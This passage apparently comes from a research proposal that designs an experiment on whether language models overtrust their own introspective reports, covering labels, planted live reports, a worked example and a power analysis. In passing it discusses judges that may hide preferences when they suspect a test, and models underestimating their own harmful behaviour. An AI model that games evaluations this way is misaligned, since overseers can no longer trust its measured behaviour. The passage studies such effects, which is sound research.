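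Such reports may not come from introspection, but an experiment on trust only requires that some are true and others false. Trusting oneself can be reasonable. In five studies using the human version of the task, *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* found that people were often highly accurate about how they had chosen, and more accurate than informed observers.

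The experimenter can turn each list of reported weights into comparisons that are either right or wrong, such as "noise matters more than price", and drop those where the estimated weights are too close to tell which is larger. Atkinson and colleagues show how to get both true and false statements from nearly the same model. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair made choices that correlated at least .9 with the intended weights, but one model's reports correlated less than .3 with its choices, while the other's correlated more than .9.

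Preferences also have the advantage that they rarely make the model look good or bad. It is embarrassing to admit that a colleague's remark swayed an answer, but not to care how noisy a washing machine is. Blandfort and Pawar found that when models saw the exact test questions, they estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour 9 points below that of AI agents in general. Asking models about themselves also raised the exam scores they predicted, but made no difference on a measure where neither a high nor a low result is better. If a judge trusts its own reports more only when they flatter it, the cause is probably this favourable bias rather than a belief in introspection.

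### Judges and sources

At least three models should each serve as both judge and source. Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 70B would be suitable because they come from different developers and anyone can download their weights. Atkinson and colleagues obtained accurate preference reports from the first two but not from smaller versions trained the same way. Adding a model nearly identical to one judge, like those Song and colleagues used, would help to show whether that judge favors its own reports because they are its own or because it favors any model similar to itself. An experimenter can make such a model by repeating the judge's preference training from a different random start.

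The three models should learn the same weights for half the characters and different weights for the other half. If Qwen and Gemma learn different weights for Macbeth, Gemma may reject Qwen's accurate report because it conflicts with Gemma's own preferences. That would be naive realism, not special trust in introspection. If they learn the same weights, a true report by either should seem equally plausible to both. So if models trust their own reports more than others' only where the weights differ, the extra trust comes from disagreement.

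Reports from every source should be correct 60% of the time, with true and false reports spread evenly across admissions and denials of influence. The experimenter should match the reports on whether they are true, not on the judges' earlier ratings, as Chae and colleagues did.

Choosing reports in this way can make a source's accuracy in the experiment differ from its usual accuracy. If Qwen is normally right 80% of the time, a judge with this information would have good reason to rate its reports above 60%. In some trials, the prompt should therefore state that 60% of the selected reports from each source are correct. If the label still changes the ratings, a belief about track records can't be the reason.

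Next, a model that is neither a judge nor a source rewrites the reports in one plain style, as in Chae and colleagues' experiment with research proposals. Someone then has to confirm that each new version makes the same claim as the original. A judge might still recognise its own way of explaining things. According to Blandfort and Pawar, the evidence that models recognise their own writing is contested, so the experiment should test this by asking each judge, in separate conversations, which unlabelled reports it wrote. The judges should also rate some of the original versions. If having actually written a report raises a judge's rating of the original but not of the rewritten version, style is responsible.

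### What the judge is told about the author

A judge sees each report in a new conversation, quoted in the user's message. The experimenter pairs reports from each real source with each of six labels, so many of the labels are false.

| Label | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| "You wrote this" | How the judge treats reports it takes to be its own |
| "Another copy of you wrote this" | Whether the same weights and name are enough, without authorship |
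| A named rival | How much a model's reputation matters |
| An invented model | How the judge treats another model with no reputation |
| A person | Whether the judge doubts all AI reports or only some |
| No label | Whether "you" raises ratings or the other labels lower them |

The main comparison is between "you" and the invented model. The label "a person" works only for reports about influences and preferences, since nobody can inject a concept into a person's activations. The system prompt should always state the judge's real name, because otherwise the judge may not show a preference for that name.

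The experiment should also put the same labels on solutions to arithmetic problems, 60% of them correct, to test whether the judge favors its own work in general.

To check for trained disclaimers, the experimenter can compare ratings under the label "a person" with ratings under the AI labels, repeat some trials without the chat format, and ask whether "this statement" is correct without mentioning introspection. Some models may decline to answer, so the experimenter needs to record refusals under each label. Lindsey found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

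A judge that suspects it is being tested might give the answer it thinks a fair judge should give. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect this. A judge that saw the same report under two labels would quickly guess the purpose of the experiment, so each conversation should contain only one report, with one label. In some trials, the judge can rate the report as part of an ordinary task, such as advising an engineer whether to rely on it when fixing a faulty prompt. Separate copies of the judge can then rate how much each prompt looks like a test. If the label affects ratings only in prompts that don't look like tests, the judge is probably hiding its preference when it suspects a test.

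### Live reports

False labels cause little difficulty in a new conversation, because nothing there contradicts them. But a live report appears in the judge's own earlier reply, below the answer it explains, so the judge could believe that another model wrote it only by believing that the conversation had been altered. Relabeling the report therefore means deceiving the judge about its own history, and the judge may notice, as Claude Opus 4.1 did when it disowned a planted word.

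Live reports should therefore keep their true labels, and the experimenter can compare three arrangements:

- The judge rates its own report in the conversation where it wrote it.
- The judge rates another model's report, with the same claim, which the experimenter has planted in the judge's reply.
- The judge rates its own report in a new conversation, where the user's message quotes the whole of the earlier one.

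If the judge rates the planted report as highly as its own, the position of the text is enough to explain the rating. If it rates its own report higher, it may be using what remains of its earlier activations, or it may find its own wording more familiar. The planted report still involves deception, so the experimenter should ask some copies of the judge whether they meant to write it, to check whether the deception worked. The quoted version shows whether the judge rates a report lower when it appears outside the assistant's turn.

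Martorell and Bianchi found that the rating question can itself shift a model's state, so live reports should concern settled facts, such as whether a remark swayed an earlier answer. An experimenter who wants several ratings should collect each one from a separate copy of the conversation, so that no question affects the answer to another.

### Three questions about each report

Pronin's observers accepted that the actors' reports were genuine and still gave them little weight. A single question about "trust" would hide this difference, so the experiment asks three questions in separate conversations:

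- Sincerity: how likely is it that the author was trying to give a true account?
- Accuracy: how likely is it that the report is correct?
- Usefulness: how much does the report change the judge's view of what happened?

The experiment can measure a report's usefulness indirectly, by comparing estimates from two copies of the judge. One copy estimates how likely it is that a remark swayed the answer before seeing any report, and the other makes the same estimate after reading one. A person can't give both estimates independently, because she remembers the first.

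How much a judge should change its estimate after reading a report depends on how accurate the reports are. Suppose that remarks swayed half of the answers, and that reports are correct 60% of the time whether or not the remark had an effect. A denial of influence is then 1.5 times as likely when the remark had no effect as when it had one, so a judge that starts at a 50% chance of no effect should move to 60%. If it moves to 75% when the denial is labeled as its own and to 55% when it is labeled as another model's, it gives its own report too much weight and the other model's too little.

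### One item from start to finish

The following example uses Qwen as the source and Gemma as the judge.

1. Qwen has to say which country has the largest area: Algeria, Argentina, Kazakhstan or Sudan. The prompt adds that a colleague thinks it is Kazakhstan, although the right answer is Argentina.
2. Qwen chooses Kazakhstan in 24 of 30 responses with the remark and in 6 of 30 without it. The rate moves from 80% to 20%, a difference of 60 points, so the remark clearly mattered.
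3. In one of the conversations where Qwen chose Kazakhstan, the experimenter asks about the remark. Qwen replies that it compared the areas and that the remark didn't make Kazakhstan a much more likely choice. This report is false.
4. The neutral model rewrites the report without changing its claim.
5. Gemma receives the question, the remark, the answer and the report in a new conversation. The label says that Gemma wrote the report earlier. Gemma has to give the chance that the report is correct as a single digit, where 0 means 5%, 1 means 15%, and so on up to 9 for 95%.
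6. The experimenter reads the probabilities that Gemma gives to the ten digits. If these are .3 for "6", .5 for "7" and .2 for "8", the average digit is 6.9, which corresponds to a rating of .74.
7. In another new conversation, the label names an invented model. The average digit is now 6.1, which corresponds to .66.

The label raised the rating by .08. Gemma didn't write this report, so its real authorship can't explain the difference. Both ratings are much too high, because the report is false. The experimenter uses this item both to calculate the label's effect and to measure how well Gemma tells true reports from false ones.

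Martorell and Bianchi averaged over digits in this way instead of sampling one. Some judges may still use very little of the scale, like the two in Chae and colleagues' study that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores. Before looking at the effect of the labels, the experimenter should check that each judge rates obviously true reports well above obviously false ones, and decide in advance what to do with a judge that fails.

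### Evidence about oneself and about others

The ratings test differential valuation. Two further tests cover the other components of the illusion.

The test for introspective weighting and self-other asymmetry starts before the judge has a report. The judge has to decide whether a remark swayed an answer, and it may ask to see either the author's account of its thinking or the author's answers to ten similar questions, five with remarks and five without. If the judge resembles the people in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, it will ask for the account more often when the author is labeled "you" than when the author is labeled as another model.

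The judge has to choose one of the two because models may not look for evidence about themselves unless someone asks them to. Christian and Mazor let models question a fresh copy of themselves that hadn't seen the person's race or gender. Without being told to avoid bias, Qwen never questioned the copy and GPT-4.1 did in 3% of cases. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen questioned the copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%.

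The test of behavioural disregard adds a record that contradicts the report. For example, the report's author denies being swayed by a remark, but the record shows that on similar questions it chose the answer the remark favoured four times out of five, and only once in five without a remark. Suppose this record lowers the judge's rating from .74 to .60 when the report is labelled "you", and from .66 to .40 when it is labelled with an invented model's name. The falls in log-odds are .64 and 1.07, so the judge gives the record less weight when the report is labelled as its own. Log-odds allow a fair comparison because the same evidence moves a rating by fewer points when the rating starts near 0 or 1. The record shouldn't be conclusive, or every rating would fall close to zero, making the difference hard to see.

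In half the trials, the record should support the report, to distinguish a judge that disregards behaviour from one that defends itself. The first will gain less confidence from a supporting record when the report is its own, while the second will accept the support and resist only contradiction. Christian and Mazor found a similarly selective but mild preference for users. When GPT-4.1 judged a dispute, it could see the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side the user was on. It accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't.

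### A passage on the limits of introspection

To test whether overvaluing introspection causes the asymmetry in a model, the experiment can use a passage like the one that removed the blind spot in Pronin and Kugler's students. Some judges first read a short, accurate text about how language models misdescribe their own arithmetic and overlook hints that changed their answers. Other judges read a text of the same length about how models translate. If overvaluation is the cause, the first text should reduce the gap between reports labelled "you" and reports labelled as another model's, for example from .08 to .02.

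The passage should describe language models in general, without naming the judge. If it lowers every rating, that alone would show only that the judge had become more sceptical, but a larger fall for reports labelled "you" would be evidence of overvaluation. A third passage, about models' arithmetic mistakes, would show whether any sceptical text has the same effect.

Models that already warn users about their own introspection may learn nothing from the passage, so if such a model's ratings don't change, that is weak evidence against overvaluation. A model may also lower its ratings just because the passage seems to imply that it should. This experiment can go further than Pronin could with her students, because the experimenter knows which reports are true and can check whether the passage makes the judge's ratings more accurate or only lower.

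### How many reports the experiment needs

Suppose the label shifts ratings by .05 on average, and that ratings under each label have a standard deviation of .25. The usual formula gives the number of reports needed under each label to detect the shift with 80% power (an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level):

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (.25 / .05)² = 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392.

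The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 392 items must be independent. Asking a judge about one report 392 times would measure the judge's view of that report precisely but show little about how the judge views other reports.

This number applies if each report appears under only one label. If each appears under both, in separate conversations, differences between reports cancel out. If the two ratings of a report correlate at .80, the differences between them have a standard deviation of about .16, and 79 reports are enough. The experimenter won't know this correlation in advance, so about 400 reports from each source is a safer target. That gives about 133 of each of the three kinds, still enough to test each kind separately if the correlation is that high. With three sources, three judges and six labels, the accuracy question alone needs about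 21,600 ratings.

Detecting that the passage changes the label's effect by .05 takes more reports, because the comparison involves four averages instead of two. Without repeated reports, it takes 784 for each combination of passage and label. Discrimination is also harder to measure than average ratings. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, the better of the two successful models had an AUROC of .647 (95% confidence interval .577 to .719) based on 190 reports. Detecting an advantage of .05 with similar data could take about four times as many reports.

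With this many comparisons, some will look important by chance. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts using one set of data, fixed their main claims, and then tested those claims once on held-out data. Three of their outcomes did not replicate as specified. The same procedure would suit this experiment. The main result would be the difference between the effect of "you" on accuracy ratings and its effect on arithmetic.

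### How the results would separate the explanations

The prediction is wrong for these models if the confidence interval for the effect lies entirely below .05, the threshold for an effect large enough to matter, for all three judges and with both new and live reports. A statistically insignificant result isn't enough, because the experiment might have been too small. With 392 reports under each label and no real effect, each interval has an 80% chance of lying entirely below .05. A clearly negative effect would also refute the prediction, even if trained modesty is hiding a tendency in the other direction, because the prediction is about how the finished model judges.

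Several of the results in the table could occur together.

| Result | Most likely explanation | The prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "You" raises ratings of self-reports by at least .05 more than ratings of arithmetic, even when the label is false and the prompt states equal accuracy | An introspection illusion, probably learned from human writing | Supported |
| The same, and the passage on introspection reduces the gap | Overvaluing introspection causes at least part of the illusion | Supported more strongly |
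| "You" raises ratings of self-reports and arithmetic equally | A general preference for the model's own work | Not supported |
| "You" raises ratings only of reports that make the author look good | A favourable bias | Not supported |
| The judge rates its own live reports above planted ones, whether or not they are correct | Traces of earlier activations make its reports more convincing, if familiar wording can't explain the gap | Supported for live reports only |
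| The judge rates its own and planted live reports equally, and both above quoted ones | Trust in whatever appears in the assistant's turn | Not supported |
| Real authorship raises ratings of the original reports but not of the rewritten ones | Recognition of, or a liking for, the judge's own style | Not supported |
| Judges favour their own preference reports only where the models learned different weights | Naive realism | Not supported |
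| Labels make no difference, but each judge is better than the others at telling its own true reports from its false ones | Self-knowledge without an illusion | Refuted if the intervals exclude .05 |
| "You" lowers ratings of self-reports, and the effect shrinks without the chat format | Trained modesty | Refuted |
| Labels and authorship make no difference, and the intervals exclude .05 for every judge | Self-descriptions that would fit any model | Refuted |
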